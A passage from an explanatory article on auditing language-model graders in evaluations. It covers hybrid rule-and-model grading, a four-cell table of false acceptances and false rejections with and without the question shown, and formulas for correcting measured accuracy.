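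Graders can also combine rules with a model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first uses a program to check answers to search questions for an exact match. GPT-5.6 Luna then grades only the answers that don't match, which recovers correct answers that are worded differently. This limits the model's influence, but the model can only raise a candidate's score, because it sees only answers that the program has failed. If 40% of a candidate's answers are wrong and the model wrongly accepts one in twenty of them, the score rises by 2 percentage points.

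The same work's mathematics prompt has the model judge whether an answer is scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, these criteria conflict, and the model has to choose between them.

Another hybrid lets the model read the answer but does not let it assign the score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* had graders pick only a category of error, which a fixed table converted into a score. In 29 of 48 comparisons between methods of selecting answers, a DeepSeek grader scoring on a five-point scale made systematic errors that worked against the difference people had found. With the table, this happened in 4. Errors in that direction matter most because they can make the worse method look better.

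### An audit with four cells

A team can run a fairly small test to find out which errors its grader makes, and therefore which of these remedies it needs. The team collects candidate answers that people have labeled right or wrong, then grades each one twice with the same model and instructions, once with the question and once without. It then counts the *false acceptances*, which are wrong answers that pass, and the *false rejections*, which are right answers that fail. Each cell of the table lists likely causes.

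| | Question shown | Question withheld |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | The grader credits the candidate with its own right answer, or excuses bad reasoning | The grader can't see that the answer breaks a requirement or addresses a different question |
| False rejections | The grader uses its own wrong answer as the key | The grader lacks a unit, a list of options or other context |

A single accuracy figure can hide how seeing the question changes a grader's errors. Suppose a team tests a grader on 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones. With the question, the grader passes 24 of the wrong answers (12%) and fails 6 of the right ones (3%). Without it, the grader passes 8 of the wrong answers (4%) and fails 22 of the right ones (11%). It makes 30 errors either way, so its accuracy stays at 92.5%.

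The scores it produces are still very different. If a is a candidate's true accuracy, f the rate of false acceptances and r the rate of false rejections, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

A candidate that is right 60% of the time scores 63% when the grader sees the question and 55% when it doesn't. A team that knows f and r can also work backwards from a measured accuracy m:

a = (m − f)/(1 − f − r).

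This correction works only if the error rates from the audit also apply to the candidate. They may not, since graders seem to supply their own answers more often when a response is untidy. It is safer to run the audit separately for each system, or at least for tidy and untidy responses.

The test set should include wrong answers to questions the grader can solve and right answers to questions it can't. To sort the questions, the team should have the grader answer them all first, then report its grading error rates separately for those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Wrong answers to questions it can solve will reveal substitution, as in a test of an extractor. The right answers to questions it can't solve will show whether it treats its own mistakes as the answer key.

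It also helps to add a few cases with an obvious result, because a grader that gives points to a blank sheet has a problem that no change to the question will fix. Lin included blank answer sheets and sheets with the official answers. The blank sheets got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers got at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288.

With 200 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 12% is uncertain by about 4.5 points in either direction. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large effect of showing the question, but not to choose between two good graders. For a finer comparison, the team should read the answers on which the two verdicts differ. There are usually few of them, and they often show what went wrong.
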